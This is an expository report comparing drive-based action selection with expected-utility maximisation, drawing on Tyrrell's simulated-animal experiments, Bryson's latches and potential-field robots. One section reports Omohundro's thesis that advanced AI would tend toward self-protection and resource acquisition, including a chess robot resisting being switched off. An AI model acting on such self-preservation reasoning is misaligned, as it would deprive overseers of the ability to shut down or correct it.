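# Heuristic drives and expected-utility maximisation as ways for artificial agents to choose actions

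## Two ways for an agent to decide what to do

An artificial agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. Action selection means choosing, at each moment, one of the actions the agent can perform. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, introduces the problem with a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator lurks nearby. The zebra can graze, head for the water hole or stand still to escape notice, but it can do only one of these at a time. Tyrrell distinguishes action selection from perception, which describes the animal's body and surroundings, and from motor control, which turns the chosen action into movement.

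Engineers have two broad designs for choosing an agent's actions. In a drive system, internal needs and outside cues determine how strongly the agent is driven towards each available action, and it takes the one with the strongest drive. An explicit maximiser estimates what outcomes each action might lead to, how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, then takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The drive design comes from theories of animal motivation such as those of the psychologist Clark Hull and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. The maximising design comes from economics and decision theory. Either design could run on the same robot with the same sensors.

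A policy is the rule that maps everything an agent has observed to its next action, and every agent has one, whatever its internal design. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agents that run on language models, writes a policy as a function from the agent's history (its past observations, actions and rewards) to a probability for each action, so its choices can be random. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats history-dependent policies as the most general kind. If a drive system and an explicit maximiser had the same policy, an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart.

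### Needs, cues and pressures

A drive is an internal variable, such as battery depletion, that raises the priority of some actions as it grows. Many drives measure the distance from a set point, the value at which a regulated variable creates no drive. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, gave a humanoid robot two regulated variables, energy and hydration, each running from 0 to 100 with a set point of 100. The deficit in each, its distance below 100, grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second. A robot that began with deficits of 20 therefore had three minutes and twenty seconds to find its food and drink, which were coloured plastic balls, before it "died".

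The set point can also lie inside the range. For the simulated animals in Khan (2025), *[Social] Allostasis*, the set point for energy is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer then has to decide whether a surplus also counts as a need. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes both options, and notes in favour of counting only deficits that a sated agent would not try to return to the edge of hunger.

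A hungry agent with no food in reach gains nothing by trying to eat, so drive systems usually combine each need with a cue, a measure of how available the relevant resource looks at that moment. The system then gives each action a pressure, a number calculated from needs, cues and weights. (Tyrrell calls a similar quantity "drive strength".) The last step is often winner-take-all, meaning that only the strongest drive, or the strongest action, has any effect.

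For example, a hypothetical delivery robot must decide whether to charge its battery or deliver a parcel first. Its battery is at 40% and the set point is a full charge, so the battery need is 0.6. The parcel need, which grows while a parcel waits, is 0.5. The charger has a cue strength of 0.5, and the parcel, which is closer, has a cue strength of 0.9. Multiplying need by cue strength gives charging a pressure of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and delivering a pressure of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the drive-based robot delivers the parcel first.

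*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes physical robots that used this rule. David McFarland and Emmet Spier programmed them in the 1990s to choose between working and recharging by multiplying cue by deficit. When no charger was in view, the energy cue was zero, so the pressure to refuel was also zero, however empty the battery. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a background level that keeps every cue above zero on the assumption that a charger exists somewhere.

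Khan's formula avoids the difficulty by multiplying each need by one plus the cue. Under this rule the delivery robot's pressures are 0.90 for charging and 0.95 for delivering, so it still delivers first. Lewis and Cañamero's formula has an adjustable factor on the cue, and at any setting below two-thirds the same robot would charge first. The robot's needs and surroundings are identical under all these rules, so any difference in what it does first comes from a modelling decision that someone made in advance.

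### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

An explicit maximiser needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It also needs a probability for each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all the outcomes that might follow action *a*. The agent computes this sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest total.

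Suppose the delivery robot's utility function gives a delivery now 1, a delivery after charging 0.7 and a flat battery on the road −10. Charging first leads to the later delivery for certain, so its expected utility is 0.7. Delivering first carries a 20% risk of going flat:

EU(deliver first) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

The explicit maximiser recharges its battery because recharging has an expected utility of 0.7, while setting off with the parcel has one of −1.2. The drive robot, in the same spot with the same battery level, has already set off with the parcel.

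The utilities must show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Two utility functions rank the walker's three outcomes identically, yet one favours taking the umbrella and the other favours leaving it at home. Similarly, if the robot gives a flat battery a utility of 0 instead of −10, it is still the worst of the three outcomes, but delivering first now scores 0.8 and beats charging. Only a change that keeps the gaps between utilities in proportion is sure to preserve the choice. For instance, if every utility is multiplied by 10 and then increased by 100, charging scores 107 and delivering first scores 88, so the robot still charges.

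The usual justification for such precise numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theorem derives them from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences obey certain rules.

### Changing the battery weight

Judged by these utilities, the drive robot chose badly, but the fix looks easy. The designer can multiply the battery's pressure of 0.30 by a weight. Any weight above 1.5 raises it past the parcel's 0.45, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.60. The drive robot then charges first, as the maximiser does.

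Suppose the next parcel is for an address next door, so the risk of going flat is zero. The battery level, parcel need and two cues are the same as before. The maximiser compares a utility of 1 for delivering now with 0.7 for charging first, and delivers at once. The reweighted drive robot still has a drive of 0.60 to charge and 0.45 to deliver, so it charges needlessly and gives up 0.3 of utility.

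| | Charge first | Deliver first | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, battery weight 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Deliver |
| Pressure, battery weight 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Charge |
| Expected utility, 20% risk of going flat | 0.7 | −1.2 | Charge |
| Expected utility, no risk of going flat | 0.7 | 1 | Deliver |

No fixed weight gives the right choice on both trips, because the trips are identical in every quantity in the pressure formula, which leaves out journey length. The maximiser accounts for journey length through the probability of going flat. Its choice flips when that probability passes about 2.7%, the point at which delivering first is worth exactly 0.7.

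A designer could add journey length to the formula, and designers do add such terms. The navigation agent in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) has a motivational signal that is a weighted sum of the missing share of the battery and the share of mission time elapsed. With enough well-chosen terms, a drive robot might match the maximiser on every trip. But the designer would have to know which features of a trip matter and by how much, much of which the maximiser computes for itself.

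The example also favours the maximiser by giving it the correct risk. If the maximiser had estimated the risk of the long trip at 1% when the true risk was 20%, delivering first would have scored 0.89, and the robot would have run out of charge on one such trip in five. The drive robot doesn't estimate risk. It uses only two needs, two cues and a multiplication, which is much of the design's appeal for a small machine with poor information.

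### Omohundro's "basic AI drives"

In writing about AI risk, the word "drive" often has a quite different meaning, which goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro uses the word for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including tendencies to protect themselves and acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro argues that such a robot would resist being switched off because it could play no more chess once it was off.

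These drives are predictions about behaviour and do not refer to any component of the machine, so an explicit maximiser with no need variables could show every one of them. Suppose the delivery robot's utility function counts only deliveries, and a breakdown on the road would make it miss ten later ones. The −10 for a flat battery then follows from the deliveries alone. The robot would guard its battery carefully without having a battery need, and its caution would be a drive in Omohundro's sense. The original drive robot is the reverse case, because it has a battery need in its code but sets off on a risky trip anyway.

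In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts Omohundro's underlying idea but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower may sometimes resist, whereas the behaviour in question is a means to an end. Bostrom points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The objection applies to Omohundro's usage but not to drive systems, where the tug is a number in the program that competes with other numbers.

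The older sense is still in use. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes giving language-model agents an internal drive, separate from the model that reasons, that would determine whether the agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing. Like the battery need, this drive would be part of the machine. From here on, this report uses "drive" in the older sense and attaches Omohundro's name to the tendencies he predicted.

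### Three questions about the two designs

The difference between the designs is partly a matter of engineering. The two robots chose differently because only one of them included the risk of a flat battery in its calculation. Researchers have tested many mechanisms and environments, and both affect how often such omissions matter and whether better ways of combining needs and cues can fix them.

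An agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser if its choices match those of some such maximiser, whatever goes on inside it. The drive robot might therefore be representable as a maximiser with unusual utilities. Several results that link consistent choice or belief to expected utility are called coherence theorems, though it is disputed whether any of them deserves the name. People often cite them to argue that a capable agent must end up representable in this way. Whether they apply to a machine that only compares pressures depends on their assumptions.

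Which design is easier to predict may depend on who is predicting. An engineer who can read the drive robot's needs, cues and weights can predict its choice with a few multiplications, without knowing anything about the trip. A customer who knows only that the trip is long and a breakdown expensive would predict the maximiser's choice correctly, but would be wrong about the drive robot with its original weights.

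## How a drive system turns needs into an action

Psychologists, ethologists and roboticists have proposed many ways of combining needs with cues and of deciding what to do when needs favour different actions. These proposals were often verbal theories with gaps. Tyrrell filled the gaps in several of them and ran them as programs in the same simulated animal, which exposed faults that were hard to see in the verbal versions.

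### Adding and multiplying

The simplest rule adds the need to the cue. An animal that has just eaten its fill but is standing beside food with a cue strength of 0.9 has a pressure of 0.9 to eat. It eats even if its only real need is to clean its fur, at 0.3. Multiplying need by cue fixes this, but a starving animal that can see no food then has no pressure to look for it, as with the robots that had no charger in view.

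| Situation | Food need | Food cue | Need + cue | Need × cue | Need × (1 + cue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, beside food | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Starving, no food in sight | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Starving, beside food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The sum is 0.9 for both the sated animal and the starving one that can see no food, although only the starving one has any reason to eat. Khan's rule, in the last column, gets both cases right. Tyrrell had chosen the same formula for thirst, scaled by 0.95, after rejecting the plain sum and the plain product.

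Other needs require different formulas. In Tyrrell's program, the pressure to flee a predator depends only on the cue. It is 0.99 when the animal clearly perceives the predator less than three squares away, and 0.40 times the cue when the predator is farther away or the perception is doubtful. The pressure to go home and sleep depends on the time of day and rises to 0.95 at nightfall. The pressure to mate is 0.30 plus 0.62 times the cue. Adding the terms does no harm here because the animal always has a reason to mate, whereas a sated animal has no reason to eat. Tyrrell set all these numbers by hand and improved them by trial and error.

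### Hull's drives and Lorenz's reservoirs

In 1943, Hull treated a drive as a single number linking many stimuli to many actions. An empty stomach and the sight of food both contribute to one hunger drive, which governs every action that serves feeding, from exploring to eating. Hull multiplied the strength of a learned habit by the strength of the stimulus, but did not specify how internal and external stimuli should combine.

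The agent compares its drives, selects the strongest, and only then looks for a suitable action. In Tyrrell's program, when thirst is strongest, the animal drinks if there is water in its square. Otherwise it heads for water it can see or remember, whichever cue is stronger, and if it has no good cue it explores.

This mechanism carries only the body's variables from one step to the next. It computes one pressure for each need, then discards all but the winning pressure, along with any information about which actions would have served the other needs. McFarland had suspected that minor needs such as grooming would never win. They did win in Tyrrell's program, but only because Tyrrell had adjusted the formulas until each need won about as often as seemed right.

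Lorenz's 1950 model gives the agent a memory of how long a need has lasted. It represents each drive as a tank of water with a spring-loaded valve at the bottom. Internal stimuli run a tap that fills the tank, and external stimuli are weights on a scale pan that help to pull the valve open. The behaviour is the water that flows out, so the water level falls only when the agent performs the behaviour. The force on the valve is the pressure of the water plus the weight on the pan, minus any inhibition from elsewhere in the nervous system.

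A constant need therefore produces growing pressure, until the valve opens with no weight on the pan. Animals sometimes behave this way. Cats that have had nothing to hunt for a long time will stalk prey that isn't there, which ethologists call vacuum activity.

As a way of choosing actions, however, the tank has a serious fault, because two equally hungry animals can have very different amounts of stored pressure to eat. Tyrrell's version adds 2.2 times the food deficit to the tank at every step. A deficit that has stood at 0.5 for a hundred steps has therefore added 110 units, a hundred times the 1.1 units added by a deficit that has just jumped from zero to 0.5.

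In the first version of the model, a single mouthful emptied the food tank and the animal walked away from its food, so Tyrrell made later versions drain 30 units per mouthful. Tyrrell also capped the food tank at 200 units and froze every tank overnight, because the animal otherwise woke with huge pressures. The water levels still drifted away from the deficits, partly because food became easier to find as the animal learned its surroundings. Tyrrell's broader objection is that the value of eating now depends on the animal's present state and its future, not on how long it has already been hungry. The model's one virtue was that the animal carried its sequences of actions through more single-mindedly than under any other mechanism.

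### Hierarchies that decide at every level

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen modelled behaviour as a tree, with broad activities such as reproduction at the top and single acts at the bottom. Activation flows down from the top, but a gate blocks each branch until the right external stimulus opens it. In a male stickleback, the sight of another male invading its territory might open the gate to fighting. A strong need therefore cannot produce the final act without the right stimulus. Branches at the same level also suppress one another, so usually only one of them stays active.

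Gerard Baerends drew similar trees for the digger wasp and the herring gull. In a gull sitting on eggs, the systems for incubation, escape and preening inhibit each other, and whichever is active controls the acts below it. An active system tends to stay active for some time. Baerends did not specify how a system selects among the acts below it, and Tinbergen's account was also too vague to program, so Tyrrell built a generic tree that selects one option at every level.

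Such a tree discards information early. Once the top level has selected feeding over drinking, the lower levels cannot take thirst into account. To make that first decision well, the top level needs nearly every cue that the bottom uses. For example, whether feeding is worthwhile may depend on whether there is fruit in the animal's own square, which otherwise matters only for eating fruit. Tyrrell calls this a "sensory bottleneck" and points out that a mistake at the top can ruin everything below it.

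### Spreading activation

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, designed a mechanism without levels. It is a network of nodes such as "drink" and "approach water". Each node lists the conditions that must hold before the agent can perform it, those it is likely to make true and those it is likely to make false. These lists determine the links between nodes. "Drink" requires water in the agent's square, and "approach water" tends to bring that about, so when there is no water in the square, activation flows from "drink" back to "approach water".

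At each step, needs and current conditions add activation to the nodes, and the activation spreads along the links. A node can then be chosen if all its conditions hold and its activation exceeds a threshold. If any nodes qualify, the agent performs the most active one, and that node's activation drops to zero. If none qualify, the mechanism lowers the threshold by 10% and lets the activation spread again.

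The lists amount to a crude model of each action's effects, so Maes's network is the closest of these mechanisms to an explicit maximiser. But the model contains no probabilities, and each condition is either true or false. If the threshold for perceiving food is 0.3, food with a cue of 0.35 counts as much as food with a cue of 0.95.

Tyrrell traced a worse fault to the links. Suppose an equally hungry and thirsty animal is standing on food, with water some way off. It cannot drink yet, so "drink" sends activation to "approach water". The animal can approach water, which would make drinking possible, so "approach water" sends activation back to "drink", and the two nodes strengthen each other. "Eat" has no such loop, because its conditions already hold. Tyrrell showed that in the simplest case "approach water" overtakes "eat" within five rounds of spreading, whatever the settings, so the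 animal may walk away from food it could have eaten. Maes had reported good results on planning problems, but an animal with many competing needs meets this situation constantly.

### Compromise between needs

Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton, two roboticists, kept the tree but removed the decisions inside it. In their free-flow hierarchy, every node stays active and passes a positive or negative score to each node below it. Only the final actions, such as moving east or drinking, compete with each other. Tyrrell compares this to a prime minister who hears every department's view of every option before choosing, and Tinbergen's tree to one who picks the department with the most pressing need and does what suits it best.

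This allows compromise. Suppose hunger and thirst score three directions as follows.

| Direction | Score from hunger | Score from thirst | Higher score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| West | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| North | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A winner-take-all agent goes east if hunger has control and west if thirst has control. It never goes north, because north is not the highest-scoring direction for either drive. An agent that sums the drives' scores goes north, because north has the highest total.

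Whether the agent should go north depends on what the scores stand for. If there is a modest supply of both food and water to the north, the agent gains by going there. If the food is to the north-east and the water to the north-west, heading north brings it nearer to both, but it will eventually have to turn to reach either one. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, give the example of a predator that stalks two birds by moving between them, in case one flies off. They also summarise Crabbe's models of when compromise is optimal. In the scenarios Crabbe analysed, blending movements like this usually brought little benefit, but Crabbe suggests that compromise between whole behaviours, such as finding food and finding shelter, may be worth more.

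The case for summing is stronger when one of the needs only rules out some actions. Tyrrell describes an animal with a hazard nearby and food to the west. If avoiding the hazard takes sole control, the animal moves south, directly away from it. But any direction that doesn't lead towards the hazard would satisfy that need, so a summing agent moves west and gets the food.

Under plain summing, movement received scores from so many parts of the tree that Tyrrell's animal only walked and never ate, drank or mated. Some of those scores counted the same benefit several times. Food in view to the west, remembered food to the west and the chance of discovering food there each added to the score for moving west, although one meal might satisfy the hunger behind all three. Tyrrell therefore reduced the scores of actions whose benefit was delayed or uncertain. An explicit maximiser would also take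 delay and uncertainty into account, but Tyrrell's penalties were fixed numbers chosen by hand, so they did not change with the actual distance to the food.

Tyrrell also replaced the sum with a rule that takes the largest single score and adds *w* times the sum of all the scores, where *w* is a fairly small weight. (The rule also adjusts for the number of scores, but this makes no difference in the example because every direction has two.) East now gets 1.0 + 1.1*w* and North gets 0.7 + 1.4*w*, so North wins only if *w* is greater than 1. With a small weight, the agent chooses East instead of North, the compromise that summing would have chosen. A free-flow hierarchy makes compromise possible, but how often the agent compromises depends on the weight the designer picks.

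### Bryson's prioritised plans

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson argues that an agent is often better off ignoring information. Her system, Edmund, puts an agent's drives in a fixed order of priority and gives each a pass-or-fail test as its trigger. On every cycle, the program checks the drives in order and gives control to the first one that passes its test. For Tyrrell's simulated animal, fleeing from predators came first and mating second, followed by going home in the evening, looking around for danger, using food and other resources, and sleeping.

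A fixed order of priority might let an important drive take up all the agent's time, so Bryson adds a rest period. After the animal has looked around for predators, it cannot act on that drive again for at least five cycles, so it acts on one lower on the list.

Each drive has a short plan below it, which Bryson calls a competence. The plan lists steps towards a goal, with the step nearest the goal at the top, and the agent performs the highest step that is possible. The mating plan has the animal copulate if there is a courted mate in its square, court if there is a mate that it has not yet courted, and otherwise search for a mate. If the mate wanders off, the conditions for the upper steps no longer hold and the animal goes back to searching, so the program needs no separate procedure for detecting that something went wrong.

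For each drive, Edmund stores the current place in the plan but not the chain of decisions that led there, so when a step ends it returns to the top of that drive's plan and checks everything again. It also discards the strength of a need. With a trigger at 0.6, hunger of 0.61 and hunger of 0.99 have the same effect, and hunger of 0.59 has none. Priority depends on the fixed order rather than on weights, so Edmund almost never compromises between needs. The animal's plan originally included one compromise, in how it used resources, but Bryson removed it during later improvements. She justifies discarding so much by arguing that the hardest part of building an agent is finding a design that works, and that a program with less to weigh up is easier to get right.

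### Dithering

Suppose an animal has a hunger of 0.52 and a thirst of 0.51, and each bite or sip reduces the corresponding need by 0.02. If the animal always acts on its larger need, it takes one bite, lowering its hunger to 0.50. Thirst is now larger, so it walks to the water and takes one sip, lowering its thirst to 0.49, and then walks back to the food. This repeated switching between needs is called dithering. If the food and water are ten steps apart and a bite or sip takes as long as one step, the animal spends ten elevenths of its time walking.

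A switching margin stops this. Suppose the animal leaves its food only when thirst exceeds hunger by at least 0.1, and that neither need grows in the meantime. After five bites hunger is 0.42 and thirst exceeds it by 0.09, so the animal stays. The sixth bite lowers hunger to 0.40 and widens the gap to 0.11, so it leaves. Its later visits last eleven bites or sips each, because it arrives with the other need already well below the one it has come to satisfy. Eating and drinking then take up about half its time.

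The cue can have a similar effect without an explicit margin. Suppose the animal multiplies each need by one plus its cue, and that at the food, the food cue is 1 and the water cue is 0.5. The pressure to drink is then 0.51 × 1.5 = 0.765. The pressure to eat stays above that for six bites, so the animal leaves after the seventh. An earlier version of the Hull-style program had dithered, but the dithering stopped when Tyrrell added cues to the pressures for food, water, warmth and mating.

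Bryson (2008), in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, builds persistence from two thresholds and a single stored bit, which she calls a latch. A need takes control of behaviour when it rises past one threshold and keeps control until it falls to a second, much lower one. Between the thresholds, the bit records whether the need is in control. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, show how much this matters in simulated primates that gain a net 1 unit of energy per step of feeding and lose 0.1 units per step otherwise. Without a latch, an animal stops feeding as soon as its energy reaches the level that triggers hunger, so it has at most 0.9 units to spare, enough for nine steps of other activity. If it began feeding at 100 units and stopped at 200, it would have 1,000 steps for other activity.

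However, a latch can make an agent too persistent. In Bryson's example, a simulated monkey whose grooming partner leaves when the monkey's need for grooming is almost met might spend five minutes pursuing another partner for five more seconds of grooming. A flexible latch addresses this with a third threshold between the other two. If something interrupts the agent when its need has improved beyond this middle level, the latch releases and the agent chooses again. Bryson measured efficiency by the time the agents had left for low-priority activities. Both kinds of latch were more efficient than dithering, but interruptions removed much of the strict latch's advantage, and the flexible latch recovered most of it.

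Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues use a more mathematical method for the same purpose. They represent conflicting motives as a landscape with several wells. An agent that has settled into one well stays there until something, such as a change in the landscape's shape, moves it to another.

All these remedies make behaviour depend on history. Two animals with the same hunger, thirst and surroundings may do different things because one of them was already eating. To predict what they will do next, an observer has to know what they were doing before.

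### Stalling

In a corridor, a constant pull of 1 draws an agent towards a goal at the far end. A hazard on the direct path pushes the agent back with a strength of 4/*d*², where *d* is its distance from the hazard. The agent moves forward at *d* = 4, where the push is 0.25, and would retreat at *d* = 1, where the push would be 4. At *d* = 2 the push equals the pull, so the agent stops. A step forward makes the push stronger than the pull and a step back makes it weaker, so the agent returns to the same spot after any small disturbance. Doubling the pull moves the stopping point to about *d* = 1.4, but the agent is still stuck.

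A winner-take-all agent would move back and forth around *d* = 2 instead of standing still, because it would advance whenever the pull was stronger and retreat whenever the push was stronger. It would get no nearer to the goal than the summing agent does.

Some fish show a similar balance. Tyrrell quotes Lorenz's description of cichlids threatening each other across a territorial border. When one crosses the border, its tail drives it forwards while its side fins row backwards, harder the further it goes.

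Roboticists call adding up pulls and pushes like this the potential-field method. The forces correspond to slopes on an imaginary landscape in which the goal is the lowest point and obstacles are hills. The robot moves downhill, but it can get stuck in any other hollow, or local minimum, along the way. The method is closely linked to drive systems. In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin runs several simple behaviours at once on a mobile robot and combines them with a variant of this method.

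Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, examined the method on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Its software divided the surroundings into cells 10 centimetres across. Each cell that seemed to contain an obstacle pushed the robot away with a force inversely proportional to the square of its distance, while the target pulled with a constant force. The sum of these forces set the steering direction. For the experiments, they switched off the sensors and entered the obstacles into the robot's map by hand so that conditions were identical in every run.

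They identified four faults that they consider inherent in the method. The robot gets trapped in dead ends, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. It may fail to go through a doorway, because the pushes from the two posts combine into one that points straight back from the opening. The third fault is that it can swing from side to side beside an obstacle, and the fourth is that it swings more violently in a narrow corridor. In one run, a section of wall jutted into a narrow corridor, and CARMEL swung back and forth until it hit the wall. In a wider corridor, it adjusted its course smoothly.

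The swinging comes from delay. For a robot moving almost parallel to a wall, Koren and Borenstein derived the condition for steady travel:

*N* × *V* × (τ + *T*) < 1

*V* is the robot's speed, τ is the time its steering takes to respond and *T* is the interval between updates. *N* measures how sharply the commanded direction changes with distance to the wall. A robot therefore breaks the condition more easily if it is fast or heavy, or if its software is slow. Koren and Borenstein complain that most researchers had not noticed the problem because they worked with simulations or slow robots.

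The trap in the corridor example is easier to escape in open space. If the hazard is small and the agent is slightly to one side of the direct path, the push has a sideways component that carries the agent around it. A dead end offers no such way out. Koren and Borenstein tried rules of thumb for escaping from traps, but these tended to produce roundabout routes. They then used a program that detected traps and had a separate planner find a new path. Traps and the other faults eventually led them to abandon potential fields. *The Vector Field Histogram* (Borenstein and Koren, 1991) presents the replacement, which steers towards the target while avoiding unknown obstacles and produced smooth motion on the same hardware.

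Isaac Asimov had built a story around this kind of balance half a century earlier. In "Runaround", published in 1942, a robot called Speedy goes to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. The order was casual, so Speedy's tendency to obey it is weak, while the makers have given this expensive model an unusually strong tendency to protect itself. The area around the pool is dangerous, so Speedy ends up circling it at the distance where the two tendencies cancel out. Because the goal and the danger are in the same place, the points of balance form a ring. Neither tendency opposes movement along the ring, so Speedy keeps moving, unlike the agent in the corridor.

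Speedy circles because the story treats the Three Laws of Robotics as pressures that add up. As Asimov worded them, however, the laws rank obedience above self-protection, so a robot that applied them in strict order, as Edmund applies its list of drives, would have gone straight to the pool and perhaps been destroyed there. The crew first try increasing the danger with chemicals, but Speedy only settles into a new balance. One of the men finally succeeds by putting his own life at risk, since the law that protects humans is strong enough to overwhelm both of the others.

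## Drive mechanisms tested in a simulated animal

Dithering and stalling are easy to produce in an example with one or two needs. Tyrrell built a simulated animal with many more needs to see how each mechanism would handle them all at once, and Bryson later put her Edmund system through the same test. Between them they ran tens of thousands of simulated lives. Neither tested an explicit maximiser, so the results only compare drive systems with each other.

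### The animal and its world

The animal lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. Before each run, the program randomly places food, water, shade, thick vegetation, cliffs, predators and potential mates on the grid. A day lasts 500 time steps, and the animal dies of old age within ten days if nothing else kills it first. At every step it performs one of 35 actions. Twenty-four of these are walking, running or looking in one of eight directions, and the rest include eating, cleaning, sleeping, freezing, courting and mating.

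Tyrrell describes thirteen problems that the animal has to solve, which Bryson groups into six: finding food and water, escaping predators, avoiding hazards, grooming, sleeping at home and reproducing. These problems make different demands. Hunger grows slowly and always comes back, whereas a predator may appear at any moment and the animal has to react at once. Near a cliff, the animal only has to avoid stepping in one direction. Tyrrell wanted this variety because much of the literature on animal behaviour concentrates on feeding, and a mechanism that handles hunger well may not keep the animal from walking off a cliff.

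The animal never correctly perceives anything more than three squares away. At night it perceives nothing outside its own square, while predators see as well as they do by day. In one of Tyrrell's examples, the animal is looking straight at a predator through vegetation and has a 26% chance of perceiving it correctly. When perception fails, the animal may miss what is there or perceive something that isn't, such as a predator in an empty square. It also loses track of its own position as it moves away from its den, and even when it is healthy, about one in a hundred of its actions goes wrong.

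The score is the number of times the animal, a male, mates before he dies. Survival counts only because it gives him more opportunities to mate. He must find a female, enter her square, court her and then mate, all without a more urgent need interrupting. Only half the females are receptive, and an unreceptive one may injure him if he tries to mate with her.

### Four worlds and 6,600 lives

Tyrrell tested every mechanism in four versions of this world, in case one mechanism happened to suit a quirk of the simulation. The first variant changed how vegetation, time of day and the animal's actions affected perception. The second tripled the variance of the animal's errors in judging its own movements and gave it a smaller memory for places. The third made actions fail more often and changed how much energy they used and how visible they made the animal. Bryson later read the program and found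 that the third variant's main effect was to make some activities, such as running and mating, much less tiring. That may be why all five mechanisms in Tyrrell's final table scored highest in that variant.

The number of times an animal mates in a single life depends heavily on luck. In the standard world, the animal with Hull-style drives mated 6.44 times on average, with a standard deviation of 6.42. Tyrrell calculated that it takes about 1,500 lives to be 95% confident that the measured average is within 5% of the true one, and ran about 1,650 in each world, or 6,600 per mechanism. To check that the score responds to the quality of the animal's choices, Tyrrell also added random noise to the strengths of the drives, and the scores differed measurably between the more and less disrupted versions.

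Tyrrell chose each mechanism's settings by hand, watched the animal on a screen, fixed obvious faults and then spent roughly equal time fine-tuning each design. An attempt to automate this with genetic algorithms, which breed new settings from the most successful old ones, failed despite a lot of computing time. Some mechanisms had several hundred settings, the best strength for one drive depended on the strengths of the others, and good settings looked bad whenever the animal was unlucky.

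The "extended" free-flow hierarchy in the table is Rosenblatt and Payton's design with Tyrrell's additions. The decision hierarchy is a generic tree in the style of Tinbergen and Baerends that selects one option at every level.

| Mechanism | Standard world | Perception changed | Navigation changed | Movement changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
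| Hull-style drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Decision hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.12 between the Hull-style drives and the decision hierarchy is not significant by Tyrrell's test. The free-flow hierarchy has a real lead over the decision hierarchy, but nearly two-thirds of it comes from the world where movement is less demanding. In the world with changed perception, chance could explain the difference between the two (3.61 against 3.48).

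### Why the weak mechanisms failed

The most informative comparison in the table is between Lorenz's reservoirs and the Hull-style drives. Tyrrell gave both animals the same procedure for choosing an action after a need was selected, so they differed only in how they calculated the pressures. Calculating pressure from a reservoir that fills over time, instead of from the current deficit, cut the average from 6.23 to 2.71. In the first version of the reservoir model, an animal that had gone a long time without a mate built up so much pressure to mate that it stopped avoiding predators. Capping the reservoirs fixed this, but the pressures still drifted away from the animal's needs.

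Maes's network did far worse. In the standard world, its animal mated about once every six lives. The loop that makes an animal walk towards water when it could be eating partly explains this, but Tyrrell had earlier found another problem in the rules for sharing out activation.

Maes had specified that a source of activation should divide its output among all the nodes it activates. Hunger activates three eating nodes, one for each kind of food, so each received only a third of what it would have received if it were the only one. Under this rule the animal never cleaned itself. Tyrrell removed the division, then found that a similar rule on the receiving side penalised any node that served several needs at once. When he removed that rule too, "Approach food" received activation from all three eating nodes, so hunger counted three times and the animal approached food even when another action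 would have been better.

No fixed rule could solve this, because the right way to combine inputs depends on where their activation started, and the nodes don't record that. Three inputs that come from one need should be counted once, but three that come from hunger, thirst and the urge to mate, as they can for "explore", should be added up. Tyrrell settled for the average of the two rules, which was still unsatisfactory. Tyrrell notes that Maes had specified her mechanism more precisely than the others had theirs, which left less room to interpret it favourably.

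The free-flow hierarchy also did badly at first. The version that simply added up scores got zero because its animal only walked and never mated. Movement collected scores from too many needs at once. The design also scored walking towards distant food about as high as eating food already there, although walking brings no benefit unless the animal then eats.

Tyrrell's penalties for delay and uncertainty were too heavy at first. The animal still moved too often, because the penalties didn't apply to some of the scores for movement, and it now ignored food in plain view even when starving. The version that scored 8.31 needed both milder penalties and the rule that favours an action's largest single score. When Tyrrell tried the new rule without the penalties, the animal again scored zero. The same tree of needs and actions thus produced both the worst and the best results in the experiment,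 depending on how the program weighted and combined its numbers.

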